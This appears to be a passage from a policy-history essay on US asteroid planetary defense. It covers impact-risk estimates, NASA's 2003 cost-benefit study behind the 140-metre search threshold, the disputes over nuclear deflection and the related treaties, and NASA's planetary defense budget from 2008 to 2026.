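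The international response has the same timing problem. In October 2013 the UN General Assembly endorsed an International Asteroid Warning Network and a group of space agencies to plan deflection missions. The Space Review credits Chelyabinsk with spurring this on, but on the day of the explosion a UN working group was already meeting in Vienna to finalize the recommendation, according to SpaceDaily's *Five Years after the Chelyabinsk Meteor NASA Leads Efforts in Planetary Defense*.

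Chelyabinsk more plausibly contributed to some smaller changes. Plesko's group at Los Alamos had done only limited work on deflection until February 2013, when it expanded its research and began working with NASA on how to respond to a larger object. That June, NASA announced a "Grand Challenge" inviting the public to suggest ways of finding and stopping asteroids. In *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg connect the explosion more loosely with NASA's new planetary defense role in 2016, which they describe as reflecting a growing concern about impacts.

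Even a much larger search of the existing kind would probably have missed the Chelyabinsk object. It was far below the Brown Act's size threshold, and it approached in the daytime sky, where ground-based telescopes can't see asteroids. The event was a reminder that impacts happen and supported the case for a space telescope, but it was a poor argument for expanding NASA's existing search.

### What the public wants

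Americans rank asteroid monitoring as the highest priority among nine NASA tasks, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 10,329 US adults conducted from 30 May to 4 June 2023 (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023, *Americans’ Views of Space*).

| Task | Top priority, 2023 | Top priority, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor asteroids that could hit Earth | 60% | 62% |
| Monitor Earth's climate | 50% | 63% |
| Basic research on space | 40% | 47% |
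| Send astronauts to the Moon | 12% | 13% |
| Send astronauts to Mars | 11% | 18% |

Asteroid monitoring has support in both parties, with 64% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans calling it a top priority. About 70% of Democrats but only 30% of Republicans said the same of climate monitoring. The DART test, eight months before the 2023 survey, produced no visible rise in support for asteroid monitoring.

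These answers suggest that a politician who supports the search has little to fear from voters, but they don't show that public opinion led to the funding. Both surveys came after most of the growth in the budget had begun, and respondents could call every task a top priority without giving anything up. A third of them had heard nothing about NASA in the past year. Spending has also never followed the public's ranking. In 2019, after a decade of rapid growth, planetary defense received about 0.7% of NASA's budget, by Dreier's count.

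### Why people neglect disasters they haven't experienced

Psychologists would expect vivid events to matter because people tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this habit, the availability heuristic, in 1973. K is more often the third letter of an English word than the first, but most of their subjects thought the opposite, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. By the same habit, people will tend to underrate the risk of a disaster that nobody remembers.

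Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, applies this to rare catastrophes in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery, but they can see the damage and learn to cooperate. People cannot learn this way from a catastrophe that has not happened in living memory, so they neglect it, which Wiener calls the "unavailability" heuristic. He also attributes neglect to mass numbing, in which people's concern fails to grow with the number of possible victims, and to weak deterrence, because a large enough disaster could destroy the courts and governments that would hold anyone responsible.

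Wiener concludes that the inability to learn from experience is the best reason for taking precautions in advance, and a better one than scientific uncertainty. He also warns that precautions need careful analysis because they can divert effort from worse dangers or create new ones. He expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public usually worries more than experts about familiar risks.

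The early history of the asteroid search fits that expectation well, since in the 1980s a few scientists worried about a danger that hardly anyone else took seriously. The Pew results fit it less well, possibly because imagined events can also come to mind easily. In an experiment on the eve of the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll found that people who had imagined a particular candidate winning thought that outcome more likely. Dinosaurs and films may have had a similar effect by giving people examples of an asteroid disaster to recall, even though they had never lived through one.

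The dinosaur-killer was much larger than the typical object NASA set out to find, and the Chelyabinsk object was much smaller, so both are poor guides to what a survey should look for. No one remembers an object of the size NASA was looking for hitting Earth, so the case for the search had to rest on estimates of how often such objects hit and how many people they would kill.

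## How was the risk put into numbers, and did the numbers persuade?

In 1994 Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated in *Nature* that an American had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in an asteroid or comet impact, roughly the same as the chance of dying in an airliner crash. Such an estimate combines how often objects of each size hit Earth with how many people each impact would kill. Astronomers can check the frequencies in several ways, but the death toll depends largely on how people would cope if harvests failed worldwide, and nobody has seen that happen.

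### Estimating how often impacts happen

NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) compares several kinds of evidence. One is the craters on the Moon, which has no weather to wear them away. Scientists count the craters on its dark lava plains and divide by the age of the plains, which gives an average impact rate over about 3 billion years. Today's rate could be different, and they also have to estimate the width of the object that made each crater.

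Astronomers use telescope surveys to estimate the present number of asteroids. They calculate what share of the asteroids on each kind of orbit a telescope should have detected, given where it pointed and how faint an object it could pick up, then divide the number it found by that share. They can also use repeat sightings to estimate how complete the catalogue of known asteroids is. If 60 of the 100 asteroids that a telescope detects are already in the catalogue, it is about 60% complete. This method tends to overstate completeness, because the asteroids already in the catalogue tend to be the ones that are easiest to detect.

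Small objects explode in the atmosphere, and infrared sensors on satellites and sound detectors record the blasts. As of 2003, those records implied that the largest object to arrive in a typical year was about 4 m wide and released about 5 kilotons of energy.

These methods go wrong in different ways, so agreement between them is better evidence than a larger sample from any one of them. Both telescope methods convert brightness to width, for example, and an error in that step would shift both results together. Airburst records measure energy directly, so they would expose the error. When NASA's team extended the telescope estimates down to objects a few metres wide, the result was close to the airburst rate. The crater estimate was well below the others for small objects, even on the assumption that small asteroids reflect more light than large ones. The team settled on one formula for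 the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than $D$ kilometres:

$$N(>D) = 942\,D^{-2.354}$$

Asteroids half as wide are about five times as common. The satellite records that Chow and Brown later analysed show more small impacts than telescope observations would suggest, but asteroids that small add little to the expected death toll.

The estimated impact rate for mid-sized objects has barely changed in decades. Nugent and colleagues compared the astronomer Ernst Öpik's 1958 estimate, 4.6 impacts per 100,000 years for objects over 130 m, with two recent models, which give 4 for objects over 140 m. They infer that surveys are probably not missing a whole class of asteroids on unusual orbits. Objects from other solar systems are a possible exception, since astronomers had found only two when the group wrote.

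### One in 20,000

*The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) sets out the calculation behind the famous figure. Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risks.

They defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, mostly by starvation, because dust would cool the surface by a few degrees for months and few countries store a year's worth of food. They judged that this would take about 500,000 megatons of energy, which corresponds to a stony asteroid about 1.6 km wide, and that an impact at least that powerful happens every 500,000 years on average. One person's yearly chance of dying this way is the chance of the impact times the chance of being in the quarter who die:

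$$\frac{1}{500{,}000} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000}$$

Over a 75-year life, that adds up to about 1 in 27,000. Tsunamis from large ocean impacts add to the risk, and Morrison and colleagues put the total at about 1 in 20,000. The result depends directly on the assumed interval between impacts. If impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe happened every 300,000 years, the risk from that catastrophe alone would be 1 in 16,000.

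The same inputs give the expected number of deaths per year, which is the sum of each possible impact's yearly probability multiplied by the deaths it would cause. Impacts that kill 1.5 billion people and happen once every 500,000 years cause an average of 3,000 deaths a year. Impacts like Tunguska add tens of deaths a year, and large tsunamis caused by impacts add perhaps hundreds. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs would kill nearly everyone, but it is so rare that it adds only about 50 deaths a year.

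Chapman showed Congress the comparison with other causes of death in 1998. These are some of the lifetime odds for Americans:

| Cause of death | Chance |
|---|---|
| Road accident | 1 in 100 |
| Fire | 1 in 800 |
| Airliner crash | 1 in 20,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 20,000 |
| Flooding | 1 in 30,000 |
| Tornado | 1 in 60,000 |
| Fireworks accident | 1 in 1 million |

Ball's *Beware bolts from the blue* repeated the comparison for readers of The Independent, along with the claim that impacts are a greater threat than grizzly bears or airline hijackings.

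But the two 1 in 20,000 risks are very different. Aircraft crashes kill some people in most years, and anyone can check the rate against death records. Nearly all the expected deaths from impacts come from one event, which would kill one person in four and has about a 1 in 6,700 chance of happening during a 75-year life. If it doesn't happen, impacts will probably kill few people or none in that time.

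The impact risk also ranks high partly because Americans are unusually safe from other natural disasters. Between 1966 and 1989, floods killed an average of 142 people a year in the United States, and tornadoes killed 80. Elsewhere, eight natural disasters between 1900 and 1985 each killed at least 100,000 people. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that, for most of the world's population, the risk from impacts is small compared with many other causes of death.

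Averaging also gives the same figure for 3,000 deaths a year over 500,000 years as for 1.5 billion deaths at once. Chapman thought the single catastrophe was worse, because no country would be left unharmed to help the others and civilization might not recover. Most other natural disasters can only get so large. Earth's crust can store only so much strain before an earthquake releases it, and the atmosphere can hold only so much rain. Very large volcanic eruptions may be an exception. Nugent's group also warns that averaging can obscure the rare impacts with global effects.

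An official could reasonably argue that money spent on flood defenses will almost certainly save someone within a few years. Expected deaths are a sensible starting point for comparing flood defense with asteroid defense, but they don't determine how much extra weight to give the end of civilization.

### NASA's cost-benefit study

In August 2002 NASA asked a team of asteroid and telescope experts, with members from the Defense Department, whether to extend the search to objects under 1 km. NASA's team first calculated how much risk would remain at the end of 2008:

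1. Divide the asteroids that pass close to Earth's orbit into size groups, each with twice the average mass of the one before.
2. Multiply the number in each group by the chance that one of them hits Earth in a given year.
3. Multiply that by the number of people an impact would affect, treating blast, tsunamis and global effects separately.
4. Multiply by the share of the group that astronomers would not yet have found.

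A 100 m asteroid would devastate everything within about 30 km. If people were spread evenly over the planet, that would kill 34,000. An object in this size group hits about once in 4,800 years, so the average is seven deaths a year. In reality, people are spread very unevenly, and only about a quarter of such impacts would kill anyone. The existing search would find almost none of these objects by 2008.

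| Type of harm | People affected per year, before any survey | Remaining in 2008 | Range for the 2008 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast | 61 | 51 | 28 to 86 |
| Tsunami | 182 | 156 | 50 to 323 |
| Global effects | 1,011 | 88 | 3 to 695 |
| Total | About 1,250 | About 300 | 81 to 1,105 |

Surveying lowers these numbers because only undiscovered objects count towards the risk. Large objects are the easiest to find and would kill the most people, so the early years of a survey remove most of the expected deaths from the estimate.

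The tsunami figure counts everyone living in the flooded area, so the "about 300" is not a number of deaths, though it is often read as one. The team expected most of these people to evacuate and suggested that perhaps 10% would die. On that assumption, the remaining risk in 2008 was about 155 deaths a year, plus property damage.

To compare the risk with the cost of telescopes, the team used the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum a government will spend on small risk reductions that together should save one life. It started from research for the US Environmental Protection Agency that put the American figure at about $7 million in 2003 dollars, and scaled this down to $1.6 million to reflect average world income. It added $98,000 per person for economic losses. The team credited a search with both amounts if it found an asteroid decades ahead, since people could then deflect it.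 If the search gave only days or months of warning, the team credited it with just the value of the lives, because people could evacuate but the impact would still destroy buildings. The team did not include the cost of a deflection mission.

It then simulated dozens of possible search systems. The costs below cover construction and ten years of operation, except those for LINEAR, an existing search telescope, which cover only operation.

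| Search system | Cost | Benefit per dollar over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| LINEAR, continued | $12.5 million | $181 |
| New 1 m telescope in Hawaii | $34.7 million | $119 |
| New 4 m telescope in Hawaii | $97.1 million | $44 |
| 2 m telescope in Earth orbit | $268.5 million | $17 |
| 1 m space telescope near Venus's orbit, with a 4 m telescope in Hawaii | $416.8 million | $11 |

Every system in the table paid for itself in its first year. The cheapest had the best ratio of benefits to costs, but that alone doesn't justify choosing it. By these figures, replacing LINEAR with the most expensive system would cost about $400 million more and add about $2.2 billion in benefits over ten years.

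Two features of the calculation made the benefits look larger. The team said that it discounted future benefits, but its published returns grow by the same amount every year from the tenth year to the hundredth. This suggests that it adjusted only for inflation, so a life saved in 2100 counted as much as one saved in 2010. That affects the hundred-year returns much more than the first-year result. The returns also imply that the team counted everyone affected by a tsunami as a death. Counting only a tenth of them would cut the total benefit by roughly half. The benefits of even the most expensive system would still exceed its cost, but the case for spending the extra $400 million would be much weaker, because tsunamis account for most of the harm from smaller objects.

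### Why 140 metres?

The 140 m threshold came from a decision to remove 90% of the remaining risk from objects under 1 km. In the simulations, this required finding 90% of the potentially hazardous objects (those whose orbits come within 7.5 million km of Earth's) larger than 140 m. Systems that could find them within 20 years cost between $236 million and $397 million. The 90% target was a judgement about what was realistic, since the cost-benefit results would have supported many other targets.

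The threshold is more reliable than the death toll because it depends on how the risk is divided among asteroid sizes, which hardly changed between the team's lowest and highest estimates. A line near 140 m also makes physical sense, since rocky objects larger than roughly that reach the ground, while smaller ones explode in the air.

But the threshold does depend on tsunamis, which do the most damage when the object is around 200 to 300 m wide. In the team's tables, objects under 140 m account for about a fifth of the remaining risk from blast and tsunamis. Counting only a tenth of the people in the tsunami figure raises that share to nearly half. A search meant purely to save lives might therefore have aimed at smaller objects, or put more effort into last-minute warnings. In 2003, some researchers already doubted the tsunami estimates, because waves from small impacts may break on the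 continental shelf before reaching the coast.

NASA repeated the exercise in its *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing Search and Characterization of NEOs* (2017). The new team also concluded that the search should keep focusing on objects of 140 m and larger, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *New report assesses status of detecting near-Earth asteroids*.

The 2003 study also lowered the priority of comets from the outer solar system. Between 1900 and 2002, 155 asteroids and two of these comets passed within about 15 million km of Earth. The team concluded that the comets made up about 1% of the threat and were not worth a separate search.

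### When does an impact become a global catastrophe?

The least certain number in these estimates is the size at which an impact starts to kill people worldwide. Morrison and colleagues thought the necessary energy could be ten times lower or higher than their central figure, so the threshold asteroid could be from just under 1 km to just under 4 km wide. Smaller asteroids hit much more often, so depending on the threshold, the lifetime risk could be as high as 1 in 5,000 or as low as 1 in 100,000.

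Ten years later NASA's team had no better way to settle the question. It assumed that an asteroid about 1.6 km wide would kill 10% of humanity by changing the climate, and that each doubling of mass would kill another 10% of humanity, up to 90% for an object 10 km wide. These round numbers roughly fit published work on dust and cooling. When the team raised or lowered the energy needed for a given effect by a factor of four, the expected deaths from global effects before any survey ranged from 322 to 3,065 a year.

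The range for the remaining risk was far wider, from 3 to 695 deaths a year. The team expected astronomers to have found about 95% of objects around 2.5 km wide by 2008, but only about half of those around 1 km. Little risk of a global catastrophe would remain if only the larger objects could cause one, but much more would remain if a 1 km object was enough.

Experts' views of the danger have also changed. *Risk to Civilization* (Chapman and Morrison) reports that participants in the 1981 Snowmass workshop tentatively put the chance of a civilization-destroying impact at 1 in 100,000 a year. Chapman and Morrison's 1993 figure for a global catastrophe was a fifth of that. *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society* (Chapman, 2003) used a 3 km asteroid as its example of an impact that could cause a new Dark Age. If 3 km were the threshold for a global catastrophe, such impacts would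 be four or five times rarer than assumed in the 1 in 20,000 estimate, and the lifetime risk would be close to 1 in 100,000.

Better climate models could partly narrow this range, but the death toll also depends on how much food countries have stored and whether they share it. Morrison's group admitted it did not know how resilient society would be.

Searching for asteroids makes the disagreement matter less, because astronomers can find nearly all the objects that anyone considers large enough to have global effects. The 2003 study's central estimate was about 1,000 expected deaths a year from global effects. By December 2025, astronomers had found 95% of objects over 1 km, which cuts that figure to 50 or fewer. Blast and tsunamis would add about 55, using the 10% death rate for tsunamis and the current completeness for smaller objects. The total is roughly 100 expected deaths a year worldwide,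 compared with about 1,100 before any survey. This is a rough update, with all the uncertainty of the original estimate.

### What the numbers changed

The search began with an appeal to prudence, not a calculation. When the House committee asked for the two workshops in 1990, it gave no probability, although the Snowmass participants had estimated one nine years earlier.

Slovic's research offers a reason a table of odds might not persuade people outside the field. Experts' ratings of a risk closely follow expected annual deaths. Other people also consider how much they dread the danger, whether anyone can control it, and what it could do to future generations, none of which the 1 in 20,000 figure measures.

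The numbers had more influence on what NASA looked for. The 1 km threshold in the 1994 House amendment and NASA's 1998 goal goes back to the 1992 Spaceguard report's assessment of how the risk varied with asteroid size. The comparison with air crashes may have helped, but Chapman presented it to the House subcommittee only after NASA had adopted the goal.

The 2003 study is the one most likely to have changed a law. Two years after it appeared, Congress raised the size threshold in Rohrabacher's bill from 100 m to 140 m. The new threshold and the 90% goal were exactly what the study had recommended, and the 15-year deadline was within its range of 7 to 20 years. The match is too close to be a coincidence, though Congress did broaden the search. The Brown Act covers all near-Earth objects, while the team wanted to find only the potentially hazardous ones, which are about a fifth of the total.

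## Why did the remedies meet so little opposition?

Almost nobody opposed the search for asteroids. It was cheap, it required nothing of anyone outside the federal government, and it would probably find that no impact was coming. Deflection was far more contentious. Scientists argued over whether to develop it at all, and the most powerful method, a nuclear explosion, conflicts with two treaties.

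### What the search would cost

Cost estimates fell between 1992 and 1995 as electronic detectors improved, then rose when planners turned to smaller objects. The total for the 1992 plan comes from *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, by the astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994), the 2002 figure from Joseph Burns's testimony in the transcript of that year's U.S. House of Representatives hearing, and the 2003 range from NASA's cost-benefit study.

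| Year | Smallest objects sought | Proposed equipment | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1 km | Six new 2.5 m telescopes | $300 million over 30 years |
| 1995 | 1 km | Two 2 m telescopes, plus existing smaller ones | About $60 million over 15 years |
| 2002 | 300 m | One new 6.5 m telescope | $125 million to $150 million |
| 2003 | 140 m | Various systems on the ground and in space | $236 million to $397 million |

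In 1995, Shoemaker and colleagues asked for $24 million over the first five years of a 15-year search and about $3.5 million a year after that. NASA was already spending about $1 million a year on searches. They kept the cost down by reusing telescopes NASA and the Air Force already had, and their estimate left out any Air Force spending. The whole search would have cost about 4% of the roughly $1.6 billion in total that NASA had committed to comet and asteroid missions by 2002.

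Rohrabacher's 2005 bill looked just as modest. According to the House Committee on Science, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost $40 million over five years. The office also found that the bill would not require private companies or state, local or tribal governments to do or pay for anything. The committee approved it by voice vote at a session whose main business, according to the chairman, was a different bill, on the federal weather and ocean agency.

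CBO's $40 million figure was much less than the search would cost, because it covered only the $20 million a year that the bill authorized for its first two years, and the committee expected the search to take 15. NASA's 2003 study implied a cost six to ten times higher, even for a search down to 140 m, which is easier than the bill's 100 m. Committee members were approving a small first payment, which is easier to agree on than the full cost.

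### Why a search is an unusual remedy

A search can remove most of the risk without deflecting any asteroids. In 1998 Chapman told Congress that if astronomers could certify 1,800 of the estimated 2,000 large asteroids as safe, the chance of an impact would be ten times lower. Sagan and Ostro put the odds against finding a dangerous one during the twenty-first century at 5,000 to 1. Congress could therefore pay for a search without expecting to pay for a deflection mission afterward.

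The search would also produce useful science, even if every asteroid turned out to be harmless. NASA's Edward Weiler told the 2002 hearing that it would give the agency a list of over 1,000 possible targets for future missions. The telescope that Burns described would discover about 100,000 exploding stars a year while it looked for asteroids. Astronomers therefore had reasons besides safety to want the equipment. This helped build support, but it also made it reasonable to question their motives.

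Progress towards the 90% goal was also easy to report. Weiler could tell Congress that NASA had found 619 of about 1,000 large asteroids and was adding about 100 a year. The rest were harder to find, but it was clear how many were left.

### NASA's objections

Weiler called a search for smaller objects premature, but he didn't dispute the danger. He said astronomers didn't yet know how many objects of around 100 m existed, and that the current search would provide better figures by the end of the decade. The groups that wanted a search down to 300 m were hoping to build the telescopes themselves. No independent group had compared one 8 m telescope with two 4 m ones, or with a telescope in space. He also asked why the limit should be 300 m, since a public debate might favour 100 m or leave it at 1 km.

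These were fair questions, and a team NASA had already appointed answered most of them in 2003. Weiler's argument that other agencies were better suited to a ground-based search was weaker. The obvious candidate was the National Science Foundation, which Burns said had a reputation for struggling to complete large projects and spent very little on solar system research. Most observing already used Air Force and private telescopes, while NASA often paid the researchers. Burns called this arrangement uncoordinated. If NASA had withdrawn, the search might have had no one in charge. The National Academy of Sciences committee that Burns represented wanted NASA and the foundation to split the cost of the new telescope equally.

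This was the most consequential opposition the search faced, and Congress overcame it with the Brown Act. A later National Academies report also credits Congress with spurring NASA to improve its planetary defense programmes over three decades.

### The 1992 fight over interception

The clash at the Los Alamos workshop in January 1992 began with a disagreement about which asteroids were dangerous. Morrison (2003) recalls that the meeting opened with a 1990 report by Lowell Wood, a weapons physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a protégé of Edward Teller. Wood and his co-authors claimed that any asteroid wider than 4 m would get through the atmosphere and explode on impact. They estimated that such impacts occurred about once a year and caused about $60 million in damage and hundreds of deaths annually.

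The astronomers were baffled because nobody had noticed these deaths. Later satellite records support the astronomers. Of the larger objects that Chow and Brown counted, only the one over Chelyabinsk is known to have injured anyone.

The remedy depended on the asteroid's size. A survey could find 1 km asteroids decades before impact, but astronomers could spot a 4 m one only at the last moment, so stopping it would take interceptors waiting on launch pads. Morrison and his colleagues wondered whether it was a coincidence that Wood's asteroids were about the size of an intercontinental missile. For the largest objects, Teller suggested a bomb a million times more powerful than any yet built.

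There was a technical case for nuclear explosives. According to Time's *Look Out*, scientists calculated that deflecting a 2 km object about 150 million km from Earth would take the equivalent of a 1-megaton explosion, and that at a tenth of that distance it would take 100 megatons, more than any weapon ever exploded. Some participants still campaigned through the summer of 1992 to keep any mention of nuclear options out of the workshop's final report. Then astronomers briefly thought that Swift-Tuttle, a comet about 10 km wide, might hit Earth in 2126. It was a false alarm, but Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, who oversaw the report, said it ended the quarrel. The two sides compromised, and the report came out in November.

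They argued again at a conference in Erice, Sicily, in the spring of 1993. Teller wanted to start practising nuclear deflection on real asteroids early, partly because he thought persuading other countries to allow nuclear devices in space would be harder than the engineering. Nearly everyone else wanted to wait. The final statement said "many of us" thought governments could put off building and testing such systems until a specific threat appeared, because the technology would improve.

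Neither side opposed the search. By January 1993 Teller had accepted a ground-based survey, and he wrote a chapter with Morrison on the points where they agreed. Morrison points out in *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth* that Sagan also supported a survey, although Sagan and Teller were bitter opponents on missile defense and nuclear testing and Teller refused even to meet him.

### The deflection dilemma

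Sagan and Ostro argued that any technology able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. They accepted that this would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude. One asteroid, 1991 OA, was due to come close enough in 2070 for explosions totalling about 60 megatons to steer it into Earth. Among the 100 or so large asteroids then known, such an opportunity would arise about once a century. If astronomers found nearly all of the estimated 2,000, someone might need only a few years to pick an asteroid and send it into Earth.

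They then compared the two dangers. The natural chance of a civilization-threatening impact was one in a few thousand per century. Nobody knew the chance that a dictator, a fanatic or a careless technician would misuse deflection technology, but they thought it was probably much higher. If they were right, developing the technology would make a catastrophe more likely. Waiting would add almost no risk, because a survey would normally give decades of warning, and by then deflection would be cheaper and safer.

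They recommended funding the search and postponing deflection. This is slightly awkward, since by their own figures a complete catalogue would cut the wait for a usable asteroid from a century to a few years. Still, no one could do harm with a catalogue without the rockets and explosives to exploit it. They also worried that maps crowded with 30,000 asteroid orbits would frighten the public into demanding defenses against threats that didn't exist.

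Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that asteroids make poor weapons because they are indiscriminate, hard to conceal and usable only once. A country able to steer one would probably already have nuclear missiles, which reach a chosen target within an hour. This is a good answer to worries about war between states, but a weaker one to Sagan and Ostro's worry about a person who wants to kill indiscriminately. Their example was Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what the German people needed to survive. Sagan and Ostro conceded that other countries would be watching an asteroid like 1991 OA and might detect the several explosions needed to steer it, but they doubted that anyone would pay to monitor explosions 300 million km away.

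The geometry also favours defense more than they suggested. An asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth has to shift by only a little more than Earth's radius to miss. To make an asteroid hit when it would otherwise pass at the Moon's distance, an attacker would have to shift it about 60 times as far, and by almost exactly the right amount. The attacker could wait for an asteroid that would pass much closer, but those are rarer.

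The case for waiting depends on long warning times, which are unavailable for comets from the outer solar system. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might make up a quarter of the serious hazard, but considered defenses against them unaffordable and too dangerous. NASA's 2003 study later put these comets at about 1% of the threat, which makes waiting look safer. But waiting still looks risky for smaller asteroids, because astronomers may find them late. They discovered 2024 YR4 in December 2024, and for a time it had a small chance of hitting Earth in 2032. That would have left only eight years to invent, test and agree on a way to deflect it.

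The dilemma depends on the probability of misuse, which nobody can reliably estimate, whereas several methods give similar estimates of the natural hazard. The idea of an asteroid weapon isn't purely hypothetical. According to Open Forum's *Planet wars*, Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox proposed a "planetoid bomb" in 1964 as the ultimate deterrent.

### Treaties and liability

Two treaties are obstacles to nuclear deflection. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in outer space, and Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans putting nuclear weapons in orbit or stationing them elsewhere in space. The Space Review describes a possible argument that Article IV doesn't apply to a device built only to stop an asteroid, because such a device isn't a weapon, but expresses doubt that the argument would succeed. In any case, the argument wouldn't help with the 1963 treaty, which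 covers any nuclear explosion in space, whatever its purpose.

Sagan and Ostro assumed that governments would relax these rules to save civilization. They may well be right about an emergency, but a government planning a test can't justify it by pointing to an approaching asteroid. Green (2019) argues in *Nuclear weapons might save the world from an asteroid strike* that countries need to change the law before anyone uses a nuclear device against an asteroid. The United States could also withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty and act alone, though according to The Space Review this would probably be highly controversial.

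Liability is a problem for every method of deflection. A mission might push an asteroid only part of the way off course, so that it hits a different country from the one it was heading for. The Space Review notes that neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the 1972 convention on damage by space objects deals with planetary defense, which leaves it unclear who would pay. A government that tried and failed might face claims from the country that was hit, whereas it could have blamed nature if it had done nothing. More than thirty years after the Los Alamos workshop, *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) still called for international agreements that countries could use at short notice.

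### Did opposition decide the order?

Detection, the least controversial remedy, came first. NASA paid for it in the 1990s and tested a non-nuclear method of deflection with DART in 2022. Nobody has tested nuclear deflection in space. This order fits the idea that opposition held back the riskier remedies, but there are other explanations for it. Morrison (1992) wrote in the Spaceguard report that any programme to prevent impacts must begin with a search, since nobody can deflect an asteroid they haven't found. Cost could also explain the order. The 1992 workshops estimated that the telescope network would cost $50 million to build, according to Time, and that robotic spacecraft would cost a few hundred million to develop and test.

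Comparing nuclear with non-nuclear deflection is more informative, because both require a search first. Nuclear deflection had influential supporters long after Teller. In Scientific American's *Back off, asteroids*, David Dearborn of Livermore argued that a dangerous asteroid that appeared suddenly might leave no other choice. In September 2013 the United States and Russia signed an agreement that American officials said could allow the two countries' weapons scientists to work together on asteroid defense. The Center for Public Integrity (2013) called this a setback for the planetary scientist Jay Melosh, who was campaigning for non-nuclear methods. No nuclear test in space followed. This is probably mainly because of the treaties and the fear of weapons in space, although ramming an asteroid is also simpler and could be enough for one about 100 m wide.

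Governments only partly followed Sagan and Ostro, who had wanted to postpone non-nuclear as well as nuclear deflection until astronomers found a real threat. NASA flew DART although astronomers had found none. Opposition seems to have mattered most where it had the force of law.

The lack of opposition was not enough to bring quick action. The Space Review attributes decades of inaction to the absence of a strong coalition in favour of a search, since the military, the human spaceflight programme and private companies gave the subject little attention. A search threatened nobody's business, but few people had a business reason to lobby for it.

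## Why did the money come so late, and what released it?

NASA had $3.3 million for asteroid searches in 2008, three years after the Brown Act required it to find 90% of near-Earth objects over 140 m. In 2019 it had $157 million for planetary defense. The White House didn't ask for a large increase until 2010, and the increases that followed coincided with plans to send astronauts to an asteroid and with a Maryland laboratory's need for work.

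### The budget record

Dreier, of The Planetary Society, compiled the figures for 2008 to 2019 from NASA's budget requests and congressional reports. The 2023 figure comes from the NASA Office of Inspector General's audit, *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The 2026 figures come from Kiraly's *You just saved NASA's budget* (2026). Amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. A US fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

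| Fiscal year | White House request | Amount provided | Part spent on DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | – |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | – |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | – |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | – |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | – |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | – |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | – |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 | – |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | 6.4 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | 16.1 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 41 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 98 |
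| 2023 | – | 135.5 | – |
| 2026, NEO Surveyor telescope only | 266.3 | 300 | – |

Dreier's figures from 2020 onward were projections, so the table leaves them out. The 2026 row covers only one project. NASA's search programme had a separate $41 million in 2025. If it kept that amount in 2026, planetary defense received about $340 million in total, or 1.4% of NASA's budget, twice its share in 2019.

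From 2008 to 2010, the White House requested about $4 million a year, and Congress provided roughly that or slightly more. Congress could have added money without a request, as it later did for DART, but the White House had not asked it to fund a plan to meet the 2020 goal. The White House then raised its request to $20.8 million for 2011. Congress provided $7.8 million that year and reached the new level a year later.

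Until 2015, all the spending went to finding and studying asteroids. DART accounted for $98 million of the $117 million increase in total spending between 2015 and 2019.

### How a legal goal went without money

The committees that set NASA's goals don't control its money. The House science committee wrote the Brown Act, but the appropriations committees decide what NASA gets, usually starting from the White House's request. If the White House doesn't ask for money to meet a goal, the goal can stay in law unfunded for years without anyone having to vote against it.

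Rohrabacher's 2005 bill was meant to close this gap. It authorized $20 million a year for fiscal years 2006 and 2007, about five times what the White House requested for 2008. According to the House Committee on Science, the bill also required NASA to send Congress a plan and a budget request for the search every year for five years.

Congress had removed both the money and the annual request for it by the time the bill became a section of NASA's 2005 authorization law. The enacted text, in Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016), calls for one report with a proposed budget in the first year and one summary of spending in the fifth. The full law authorized $17.93 billion for NASA in 2007 and $18.68 billion in 2008, according to the Legislative Bulletin's *S. 1281 National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act of 2005* (2005), but the Brown Act section reserved none of it for asteroids.

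The first $20 million would have come too late for NASA's 2006 budget anyway. House and Senate negotiators settled that budget in early November 2005, seven weeks before the Brown Act became law. They agreed on $16.46 billion, as SpaceRef's *NASA Excerpts from Conference Report on H.R. 2862* (2005) shows.

Keeping the $20 million in the law wouldn't have guaranteed that NASA received it for 2007 either. AIP reported that earlier in 2005 the House had passed a bill authorizing $16.97 billion for NASA in 2006, although appropriators in both chambers had already written lower figures. The final appropriation was about $500 million below that authorization, a shortfall 25 times the proposed asteroid money. But in 2001 Congress gave NASA $483 million more than it had authorized. A line for asteroids in the law would still have given advocates a figure to cite each year.

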